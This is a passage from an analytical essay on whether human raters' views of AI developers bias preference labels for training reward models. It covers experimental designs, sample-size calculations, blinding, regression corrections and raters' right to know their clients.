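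Raters in production rarely see developers' names, so a test that prints the names above the answers probably overstates the effect of names that raters have to guess. A null result would be more useful, because if printed names don't change anyone's choice, even among people with strong views about the developers, guessed names are unlikely to do so.

Comparing vendors takes more care, since they often handle different tasks, as Scale AI and Translated did for HelpSteer3-Preference. A crossover design deals with this by giving both vendors the same items and switching what each one hears about the client halfway through. Suppose the marked answer would normally win 50% of the time. Vendor 1's raters favor it by 3 points, everyone drifts 2 points away from it in the second half, and hearing that the client is A rather than B costs it 4 points. The results would be:

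| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 | Client A: 49% | Client B: 51% |
| Vendor 2 | Client B: 50% | Client A: 44% |

Comparing the vendors in the first half alone gives an estimated effect of only 1 point. Subtracting B from A within each vendor gives −2 and −6, which average to the correct −4. The drift is a realistic worry, since Beck found drift in hate-speech labels.

In a crossover, raters can't forget the first client when they hear about the second. With only two vendors, a pay cut at one of them halfway through could also look like an effect of the client's name. Randomizing the order among raters within each vendor is safer.

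### Asking raters who fear the payer

Raters who think the vendor will read their survey answers have a reason to praise the client. The simplest remedy is for someone else, such as a university, to survey the raters, keep their answers from the vendor, and match them to preference labels using a code for each rater. The survey could ask raters to score their opinion of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta from 1 to 7, along with a bank and a supermarket. The extra companies disguise the purpose a little and help to separate raters who dislike OpenAI from those who give every company a low score.

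Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Bias in the Loop*, the experiment on AI-generated labels described earlier. They asked 3,187 people on Prolific six questions about AI and automation. A week later, they invited the same people to a seemingly unrelated task, checking greenhouse gas figures from company reports. The participants had typically completed more than 500 tasks on Prolific, so few would have connected the survey with the later task.

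Only 39% of the people surveyed did the second task, so the team hired others who had not taken the survey. These workers performed like the surveyed people who viewed AI more favorably, which suggests that a survey can miss part of the usual workforce. Raters with a grievance might be even harder to keep in a study.

Some raters won't trust an outside survey either. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains methods that political scientists have developed for such cases. One is the list experiment, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A 1997 study of racism gave one group a list of three things that might upset them, such as a higher gasoline tax, and gave another group the same list plus "a black family moving in next door". The averages were 1.95 and 2.37 items, so the fourth item upset about 42% of people.

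For raters, the three ordinary items could be late payment, unclear instructions and slow software, and the fourth "the way OpenAI behaves". If the group shown three items averaged 1.60 and the group shown four averaged 1.85, about 25% of raters would be upset with OpenAI. A rater's answer reveals their own view of OpenAI only if all four items apply or none do. But with 500 raters in each group and a standard deviation of 0.9 items, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for a direct question to the same 1,000 people.

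An endorsement experiment measures whether attaching a name to a proposal changes support for it. In the 2008 US presidential campaign, researchers asked people about an immigration proposal and varied whether the question named Barack Obama or John McCain as its backer. Raters could similarly get a question about a proposal to make AI companies publish their safety tests, with or without the words "backed by Google". If support is lower with those words, that suggests dislike of Google. But raters may also use the name to judge the proposal itself, so a rater who likes Google might still suspect that a rule it supports is weak.

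Both methods describe groups, so they could show that one vendor's workforce is more hostile to Google than another's, but not which labels came from the hostile raters. Only the independent survey, of the three methods, can identify those labels.

### How many labels the test needs

Suppose the marked answer wins 50% of the time when the client is anonymous, and the developer wants to detect a rise or fall of 3 points when raters know the name. Strong training can magnify a shift of that size, as the earlier example showed. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the number of independent labels per group is

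n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × 0.515 × 0.485 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360

where 0.515 is the average of the two win rates. Labels from one rater aren't independent, though, because someone who has picked the marked answer once is a little more likely to pick it again. The design effect, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to groups of raters, corrects for this:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per rater and ρ is the correlation between labels from the same rater. With 50 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 3.45. Each group then needs about 15,000 labels from 300 raters, so three groups need about 45,000 labels from 900 raters.

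| Labels per rater | Labels per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,360 | 4,360 |
| 10 | 6,300 | 630 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 300 |
| 200 | 48,000 | 240 |

Asking each rater for more labels soon stops helping. Even with unlimited labels from each person, the experiment would need about 220 raters per group. The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, but probably a plausible one. When planning their study, Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier labeling data. If that figure assumes ten tables per person, as in their task, it implies a correlation of about 0.03.

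Keeping the groups from talking to each other can require many more raters. If raters share a chat group, the vendor may have to give whole teams the same information about the client. Suppose each team has 20 people who produce 1,000 labels between them. Even a correlation of 0.01 across all of a team's labels raises the design effect to 11, and each group then needs about 48 teams. A vendor with six teams can't run this version of the test well, however many labels it collects.

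Testing whether critics and admirers react differently to the company's name needs at least as much data as testing for a 3-point average shift across all raters. If naming the company moves the admirers, who are half the raters, up by 3 points and the critics down by 3, their reactions differ by 6 points and the same sample is enough. If only the critics move, the difference is 3 points and the test needs four times as many labels.

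### Searching existing data

A developer that can't run an experiment can look for the effect in labels it already has, provided it also has a measure of the raters' attitudes. A suitable model is

log-odds of choosing A = q + (γ + δ × attitude + u) × (z(A) − z(B))

This is a version of the extended formula used earlier. Here q is the difference in quality between the two answers, γ is the average rater's lean toward the marked answer, δ is how much that lean changes with attitude, and u is the lean peculiar to one rater. The model is multilevel because it estimates raters' individual leans and the overall pattern together, and pulls the estimates for raters with few labels toward the average.

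The important number is δ, the coefficient on the rater's attitude multiplied by the feature. Suppose attitude runs from −1 to +1, γ and u are zero, and δ is 0.4. A strong critic then chooses the marked answer over an equally good one 40.1% of the time, and a strong admirer does so 59.9% of the time. Attitude has to be multiplied by the feature because attitude alone can't predict the choice when it is arbitrary which answer is A and which is B. Several raters also need to judge each pair, so that the model can separate the quality of the answers from the raters' opinions.

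*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire et al., 2026) fitted models with terms like δ to ratings of harm. It had 100 people score the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 and recorded each person's background and values. Political affiliation, for example, changed how much weight people gave to harm to children. Such interactions were real but small. Raters' traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores when the model ignored how traits combine, while features of the prompts explained 27%. An effect of attitude toward a developer could easily be just as small, which is another reason to collect plenty of data.

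Another approach comes from educational testing. If boys and girls who do equally well on the rest of an exam differ on one question, that question may be unfair. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. The same method can check whether groups of raters judge items of equal quality differently. Suppose critics and admirers of a company both choose the better answer 73% of the time in pairs about cooking and programming. In pairs about the company, critics choose the more favorable answer 45% of the time and admirers 60%. The cooking and programming pairs make it unlikely that one group is better at the job. But the method can't show which group is right about the company, and it misses any bias that both groups share.

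Control items with objective answers help with that problem. The developer can include factual errors that flatter the company, such as an inflated safety record, and errors that make it look worse. Suppose critics catch 90% of the flattering errors and 80% of the unflattering ones, while admirers do the reverse. Both groups average 85%, so a check of overall accuracy would not reveal the difference. The controls also need to include true statements, because in Beck and colleagues' experiment, the skeptics who caught more of the AI's errors also rejected more of its correct answers.

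### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

Quality checks often measure how much raters agree with one another. On two equally good answers, neutral raters choose at random, so two of them agree 50% of the time. If every rater has a = −3, each rejects the marked answer 95.3% of the time, and two of them agree

0.953² + 0.047² ≈ 91%

of the time. The prejudice makes the data look excellent. With a milder shared attitude of −0.4, agreement is 52%, which nobody would notice. Beck and colleagues make a related point about workers who all see the same AI suggestions. High agreement may overstate the quality of their labels, because the suggestions lead them into the same errors.

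Agreement with the developer's own staff has a similar weakness. According to Coyne, OpenAI used a soft cutoff for InstructGPT that tended to exclude candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce the researchers' judgment, but if the researchers are fond of their company, the cutoff could favor raters who feel the same way and whose labels would therefore match the gold answers.

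Disagreement is more informative when the analyst knows who disagrees with whom. If two answers are equally good and raters fall into opposed camps at a = ±3, two randomly chosen raters agree 50% of the time, while two from the same camp agree 91% of the time.

### False leads

Attitudes and labels can be correlated even if the attitudes have no effect. Suppose half the raters are older and half are younger, and that 60% of the older raters dislike the company, compared with 30% of the younger ones. Older raters choose the more cautious answer 60% of the time and younger raters choose it 50% of the time, whether or not they dislike the company. Raters who dislike the company will still choose the cautious answer more often overall, because they are more likely to be older.

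Two-thirds of the critics are then older, compared with 36% of everyone else. Critics choose the cautious answer 56.7% of the time, and the others choose it 53.6% of the time. Age explains all of this 3-point gap, which is the same size as the effect the experiment above is designed to find.

The example is invented, but raters often differ in such ways. In PluriHarms, liberals, men and more educated people tended to give lower harm ratings. In Beck and colleagues' study, people aged 35 and over missed fewer of the AI's errors than younger people did. Politics is an obvious risk because it may affect both what people think of a developer and how they judge an answer about immigration. An analyst can compare raters who share traits such as age and politics, but only if someone recorded those traits. Randomly assigning the client's name avoids this problem without a list of every relevant trait.

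Raters can also come to dislike a company because its model gives bad answers. In that case, their low ratings for the model are accurate, and removing these raters' labels would make the data worse. Research that Beck and colleagues review has found that people turn against algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans.

A few early mistakes by a model may not change how raters treat its later suggestions. Beck and colleagues began the task with either three correct or three incorrect AI suggestions, chosen at random, and this made no meaningful difference to how people handled the next seven. But the researchers measured attitudes only before the task, and months of work on one model could have a much larger effect.

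The best way to tell whether raters' opinions of a developer affect their labels, or the answers they rate affect their opinions, is to ask for their opinions before they start and again every few months. If a rater's opinion in March predicts a change in their labels between March and June, the opinion at least came first. If low ratings in March predict a worse opinion in June, the answers they rated are the more likely cause of the change in opinion.

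When a scandal about a developer breaks, an analyst can also compare the same raters' labels before and after it, and check whether labels from raters on another developer's project changed too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for sudden changes of this kind around new instructions, new model versions and new vendor policies. Any of these could happen in the same week as the scandal, which would make it hard to tell which one caused the change.

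### Consistency tests on PRISM and PluriHarms

Another possible check is whether each rater scores similar items consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PRISM and PluriHarms in a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They looked for pairs of identical or very similar items rated by the same person, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100.

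In PluriHarms, 35.7% of such pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM, the main result is 19.9% of 683 pairs, but a check with the same similarity threshold gives about 55% of nearly 44,000 pairs. The two PRISM figures presumably come from different ways of selecting pairs, so neither is a firm estimate. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" ("Hi there! How can I help you today?") ratings of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for much the same way of sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

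Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to have flipped fewer harm verdicts than the 18.6% mentioned earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone, from the more consistent half, or from the less consistent half. Filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and filtering out the more consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% seems to be the sum of these two percentages.

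Filtering out inconsistent raters removes noise, but it can also unintentionally change whose opinions count. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the rest, so keeping only that half makes the dataset stricter.

A rater with a steady attitude toward a developer would pass these tests easily. If a rater takes 20 points off every refusal that cites company policy, the same refusal gets the same reduced score each time. For comparisons, the chance that a rater repeats a choice is calculated in the same way as the chance that two raters with the same bias agree. A neutral rater who sees two equally good answers twice makes the same choice 50% of the time, while a rater with a = −3 repeats the choice 91% of the time. Dropping inconsistent raters could therefore leave a larger share of biased ones.

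Ghafouri and colleagues recognize the general problem that consistency tests can't detect raters who interpret "helpful" differently but apply their own meaning reliably. They recommend using differential item functioning to detect these differences.

Repeated items are still worth including because they catch random clicking, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items adds only about $250 to a $5,000 project. The developer could also use them to test for this effect by adding the company's name to the text, or removing it, the second time a pair appears. A rater whose choice often changes with the name, but rarely changes when a pair is repeated unchanged, is probably reacting to the company.

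### What PRISM could test

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) describes a dataset that already has much of what an analyst would need. It identifies 1,396 raters by code and records which model wrote each answer. In the first turn of a conversation, raters scored answers from up to four models, often from different companies. In later turns, they scored two answers from the model they had liked best. A rater's attitude toward a company could affect the first-turn comparisons but would mostly cancel out in the later ones.

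An analyst could use the first turns to test whether some raters consistently favor one company's models, after adjusting for length, formatting and refusals. The spread of these preferences would give a rough ceiling on how much individual attitudes could matter in this dataset. It would be rough because some raters may just like a company's style. It would also leave out any dislike that all raters shared, because the spread only measures differences between them.

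Participants chose their own topics, so differences between groups' ratings may also reflect what each group asked about. Kirk and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which men ask more about aliens and rate GPT-4 lower because it answers those questions poorly. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, but this doesn't show that Americans dislike Google, because they may have asked different questions or wanted different answers.

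Analysts can't use PRISM to directly test the effect of raters' attitudes toward AI developers, because its survey didn't ask about them. The survey covered participants' experience with AI, how they wanted it to behave, their values and their backgrounds, but not their political affiliation. An analyst could search for company names in the written feedback participants left on 8,011 conversations, but the few people who mention a company unprompted probably have unusually strong opinions.

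A follow-up survey could supply the missing attitudes by asking the original raters about OpenAI, Google and the other companies. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 of these raters after two years, with their consent to link the new data to the old. However, raters' opinions may have changed since 2023, and some may have formed them while using these companies' models. The sample would also be small. At about six conversations each, 530 people provide about 3,000 first turns. With one comparison per turn and an even split between critics and admirers, a sample of that size could reliably detect a gap of about 5 percentage points but not one of 3.

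## How to reduce the effect and what each remedy costs

Whether a developer should remove the influence of raters' opinions depends on what it wants raters to do. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence model, raters supply independent information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, raters have some right to decide how the system behaves, because they represent the public.

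### One label under three models

Suppose a user asks how the developer treats the people who rate its models. One answer defends the company's labor practices and the other criticizes them. A rater whose pay has just fallen gives the defense a lower rating. Coyne doesn't discuss such a case, but the three models lead to different conclusions about it.

Under the extension model, the label is a mistake if the designers would have preferred the defense, and they are free to overrule it. But designers may want accurate answers even about their own company. In that case, a rater who knows how the vendor pays people could be a better guide to what the designers want than the designers' own first impression.

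Under the evidence model, the value of a label depends on what the rater knows. If the defense claims that raters earn money while they wait for tasks, and the rater knows they don't, the label is good evidence, and the developer would be irrational to ignore it. The rater's anger is a reason to check the claim, not to discard the label. If the rater has no relevant knowledge and simply resents the company, the label is weak evidence. If the developer instead wants to know what the public thinks of the two answers, the label is one response in a poll, and the sample is unrepresentative because it consists entirely of people who work for the company's vendors, a tiny part of the public.

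Under the authority model, a lone rater has no special standing, but Coyne argues that a group can if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to let them decide. Commercial workforces probably meet neither condition. If a workforce met both, the developer couldn't discard raters' labels because they were critical of it, just as a government can't discount the votes of people who dislike it.

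Coyne recommends using the extension model of annotation for style, the evidence model for facts, and the authority model for political controversies. Extension suits style because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. A question about labor practices involves all three, so the developer's staff could decide on the tone, people with relevant knowledge could check the claims, and a representative panel could decide whether the AI should call the practices fair. Splitting the question this way takes more labels and computation, and someone still has to decide how much each judgment counts.

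The developer also has a stake in the result. Coyne warns against claiming to defer to raters' independent judgment while overruling them, because this makes the raters seem responsible for the developer's choices. A developer that removes labels critical of itself should at least disclose this.

### Hiding which model wrote an answer

Blinding can hide which model wrote an answer or which company ordered the work. Hiding the model costs almost nothing, and few people would object to it. Arena reveals the two models' names only after the visitor has voted, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site also has modes that show the names from the start, but LMArena, which runs the site, excludes those votes from its rankings.

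A model's writing can still reveal which model it is. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports that software could identify models on an anonymous leaderboard with more than 95% accuracy. Cho and Kim (2026) found in *InterPol* that newer models were also identifiable, even among closely matched competitors.

General-purpose chatbots can now also recognize some companies' models from a single text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name the company behind each text without giving it a list of candidates. It was right for 98% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but for only 20% of texts from eight other companies' models. It usually mistook Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for Claude. If raters make the same mistake, those who dislike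 Anthropic could rate Moonshot's answers lower.

People seem to be much worse at this, although most of the evidence concerns telling AI text from human text. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, found that 1,054 participants couldn't reliably distinguish AI-written from human-written news and got worse after about 30 judgments. In a Japanese experiment reported in *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, participants recognized only 31.5% of human texts as human.

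Practice, however, makes people much better at telling AI writing from human writing. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five frequent users classified 300 articles as human or AI, and their majority vote was wrong only once. Raters who read chatbots' answers all day are probably more like these five than like the general public.

*Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (Ozcan and Allaf, 2026) is the most direct test of whether people can recognize a particular company's model. Three orthodontists scored answers from Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini without seeing the models' names, then guessed which model had written each of 30 answers. They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from chance. Ozcan and Allaf conclude that the blinding held, but there were too few guesses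 to tell whether the orthodontists had a slight ability to recognize the models or none. They did poorly even though Gemini's English answers were about twice as long as the others.

When raters recognize answers this poorly, their attitudes toward the companies have little effect on their ratings, as in the earlier example of raters who have to guess. If a rater with a = −0.4 guesses separately which company each answer came from, is right 42% of the time, and spreads the wrong guesses evenly over the other two companies, the disliked company's answer wins 48.7% of comparisons with an equally good one. If the rater could identify the companies as well as Claude Opus 5.5, it would win 40.4%, almost the same as with the names visible.

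Some blinding procedures make models unnecessarily easy to recognize. In *Freely accessible large language models for parent education in pediatric immune thrombocytopenia*, the researchers replaced the models' names with letters but gave each model the same letter on every question, so a reviewer who formed a low opinion of "B" could carry it from one answer to the next. Revealing names after every vote, as Arena does, may also help regular voters learn to recognize each model's style. A developer can avoid both problems by changing the letters for each question and withholding the names until the end. It should also ask raters afterward to guess which models they rated. *The Alberta Quality Assessment Tool*, a checklist for medical studies of language models, recommends this kind of check.

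Blinding can also fail because the quality of an answer can reveal its source. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) compared answers about mouth cancer from models with and without access to a medical guideline. They deleted the citations, but three experts still identified which answers drew on the guideline in 98.5% of 1,498 guesses. Vollmer and colleagues suspect that the experts recognized those answers because they were more complete. If so, editing could not have hidden the difference without making those answers worse.

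The failed blinding didn't obviously distort the comparison in that experiment. The experts scored answers that used the guideline 0.61 points out of 5 higher for accuracy, and an AI judge that didn't know which answers had used it scored them 0.64 points higher. The judge could share the experts' biases, though. Hiding names from AI judges has had mixed results. Most of the self-preference remained in Ansari and colleagues' medical test, but it disappeared in Chae and colleagues' test, which left no writing style to recognize.

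A developer could go further and have a model rewrite both answers in one neutral style. But the developer wants raters to judge tone and formatting too, so the labels would no longer describe the answers its model gives.

### Changing who rates and how they work

Using several vendors limits the influence of any one workforce, but it only averages the raters' attitudes. Suppose 60% of raters at one vendor have a = −0.4, compared with 10% at another, and everyone else is neutral. The company's answer wins 44.1% of comparisons with an equally good one at the first vendor, 49.0% at the second, and 46.5% if each supplies half the labels. The mixture is worse than using the second vendor alone, but the developer usually doesn't know in advance which vendor that is. Using both also lets the developer notice that the vendors differ. Using several vendors doesn't help much if every rater has read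 about the same scandal.

Each extra vendor needs its own contract and weeks of calibration. Multiple contracts can also create grievances among raters. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) cites SOMO's finding that such contracts let large technology companies shop around for a better price, which puts pressure on raters' pay.

Better pay would remove one reason for resentment, and it could also keep raters from handing their work to a chatbot. Dias found that Brazilians checking posts and advertisements for Meta, through the vendor Appen, earned about 10 cents for each one. With 90 seconds per item and poor guidelines, many used ChatGPT to do the classification. If raters did the same with preference tasks, their labels would reflect the leanings of an OpenAI model, including any about AI companies.

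If each comparison takes three minutes, 100,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours, so raising raters' pay by $5 an hour costs $25,000 before the vendor's fees. The benefit is much less certain. In Kube and colleagues' library experiment, a pay cut reduced output but a raise didn't increase it, which suggests that avoiding pay cuts matters more than giving raises. Raters who know which developer paid for the raise might also start to favor that developer.

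A complaints channel costs less, at least before anyone acts on the complaints. It would give raters a way to object without altering their labels, and the developer might learn that a vendor pays late before the anger spreads. Raters may not trust a channel that only the vendor reads. Under Appen's terms, according to Dias, workers must not discuss confidential information in groups outside the company's own channels, so an independent organization would be a better host. There seems to be no published test of whether higher pay or a complaints channel changes preference labels, but fairness is a good reason to offer both.

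When an independent group collects the ratings, the developer no longer pays the raters, which removes much of their reason to please it. For *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), seven advertising and marketing organizations invited their members to compare anonymous answers to creative briefs. The 678 volunteers cast 11,012 votes, or about 16 each. These votes are useful for comparing models, but a developer training a new model needs far more labels, all on that model's own answers. Volunteers also have opinions about AI companies, and people who work in advertising may have strong ones.

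Developers can influence independent data too. According to a study covered by The Decoder, a technology news site, Meta privately tested 27 models on Arena between January and March 2025, and developers who did this published only the best performer. This can raise the published score by luck alone. If ten versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above that version's true level.

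Whoever collects the labels should store each one with a rater code, a vendor code, the date and the version of the instructions. This costs very little, and without these records the developer can't run most of the tests for the effect or remove a bad batch later.

Recording raters' views of developers puts their privacy at risk, especially if they also write comments. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name who wrote 55% of about 15,000 unpublished peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. Success depends on how much of a person's writing the model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly attributed none of 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. Most raters are probably safe, but a journalist or academic who takes up rating work might not be. Storing the comments separately would help. So would having an outside body hold the key that links codes to names, because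 a developer that could look up which raters dislike it might be tempted to drop them.

### Setting the attitude term to zero

A developer can also keep the labels unchanged and correct for raters' attitudes afterwards. Arena does something similar for style. Its ordinary scores come from a regression that estimates each model's strength from the votes. LMArena's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* explains how the site adds style terms to that regression, so that a model gets less credit for wins that its style can explain.

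To correct for raters' attitudes, the developer can use the regression from the previous section, in which γ is the average rater's lean toward the marked answer and δ is how much that lean changes with attitude. The developer estimates δ from raters whose attitudes it has measured, then sets attitude to zero for everyone and calculates how often a rater with no view of the company would have chosen each answer. It trains the reward model on these corrected rates. The strong critic in the earlier example chose the marked answer over an equally good one 40.1% of the time, and the corrected rate is 50%.

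If raters are supposed to represent the public, the developer should match the public's attitudes, which may not be neutral, rather than set attitudes to zero. Suppose 60% of raters are critics with a = −0.4, but only 30% of the public are. The developer can give each critic's label a weight of 0.5 and each other label a weight of 1.75. The marked answer then wins 47.0% of the time, compared with 44.1% before weighting and 50% with attitudes set to zero. Weighting reduces precision, so 10,000 weighted labels are only about as precise as 7,300 ordinary ones.

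Correcting for raters' attitudes goes wrong when the marked feature is also a sign of real quality. Suppose one of two answers defends the company and leaves out a wage dispute, which makes it worse by 0.4. Only raters who went through the dispute notice the omission, and they also dislike the company. Everyone else thinks the answers are equally good. The regression attributes the critics' 0.4 lower rating to their attitude. Setting attitude to zero then makes the two answers equal, which removes the effect of the only accurate labels.

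More data of the same kind can't prevent this, because the labels would look the same whether the critics' lean of −0.4 came from knowledge, dislike or any mixture of the two. To separate them, the developer needs fact-checkers, or an experiment that randomly varies whether raters know who the client is. Removing γ as well would be even riskier. If all raters mark down refusals that cite company policy, they may be biased against companies, or those refusals may be unhelpful.

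*Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that correcting for which system wrote each response can leave little signal in preference data. In the dataset it examines, people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video, each written by a different AI system. The systems' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always picking the system with the higher win rate matched the human choice in 66% of pairs, without looking at the video or the text.

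Yang and colleagues then trained a reward model with separate parts for content, length and the system's usual win rate. They forced the content part to be unrelated to the other two and used it alone to predict people's choices. It scored 50.5 on a measure where random guessing scores about 50, compared with 61.3 for a version without this correction. People may have been choosing only a familiar style, or some systems may have written better descriptions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may have removed that quality too. When they repeated the test with a model that also took the video as input, the corrected model was biased against the systems that usually won.

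The same question about length applies to the orthodontic study. Gemini's English answers scored highest, at 4.04 compared with 3.86 for GPT-4o and 3.85 for Claude. After Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length, Gemini's overall advantage became a small disadvantage. The adjustment is right if raters were simply impressed by long answers, but it penalizes Gemini for being thorough if the longer answers covered more of what patients had asked.

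Yang and colleagues recommend balancing the data so that, in pairings between any two sources, each wins equally often. Applied to developers, this would stop a reward model from learning that one company's answers usually win, but it would also hide any real advantage those answers have. Yang and colleagues also recommend collecting several people's judgments on each pair, though this wouldn't remove a bias that the raters share.

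### What raters are entitled to know

Hiding the developer's identity from raters could in principle protect labels from both grudges and the wish to please, and vendors already keep many clients secret, mostly for commercial reasons. For most tasks the gain is probably small, because a general dislike of the developer cancels out when its models wrote both answers. Clearer instructions would also deal more directly with raters' guesses about what the developer wants. Secrecy matters more when the questions are about the company itself. In that case, the developer can avoid revealing its identity by including the same questions about several rivals.

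Raters who aren't told who they are working for can't refuse work they object to, such as military work. Milagros Miceli, a sociologist who studies data work, told Dias that "all workers should know who they are working for". Dias also describes a Bureau of Investigative Journalism investigation that found gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped the US military through Appen. Improving the accuracy of some labels by a point or two is a weak reason to withhold this information from raters.

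Blinding also requires much less secrecy than vendors impose. The client's identity needs to be hidden from raters only while they are producing labels, so blinding can't justify forbidding them to name the client years later or to compare pay with colleagues.

One compromise is to tell raters who the client is only after they finish labeling. Raters would agree to this at the start, as patients in a drug trial agree not to know which treatment they are getting. This works best for short projects, because raters who stay for another project with the same client will already know who it is. Raters who would have refused to work for the client also find out too late, unless they can withdraw their labels. Withdrawal is hard to arrange when the developer receives labels every week and may already have trained on them.

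Another remedy is to tell raters before they sign up what their work will be used for, such as a commercial chatbot, a weapons system or police surveillance. Raters could then refuse a kind of work without learning who ordered it. The categories have to be specific, because a label like "image recognition" could cover both a shopping app and a military drone.

To accommodate raters who object to a particular company, a vendor could publish its full list of clients and let raters exclude any of them. A rater who excludes one of ten clients still wouldn't know which of the other nine a task is for. The vendor would have to give up some commercial secrecy, and an excluded company's labels would come from a pool with fewer of its critics. The vendor would also have a record of which raters dislike which developers, which it should not share with the developers.
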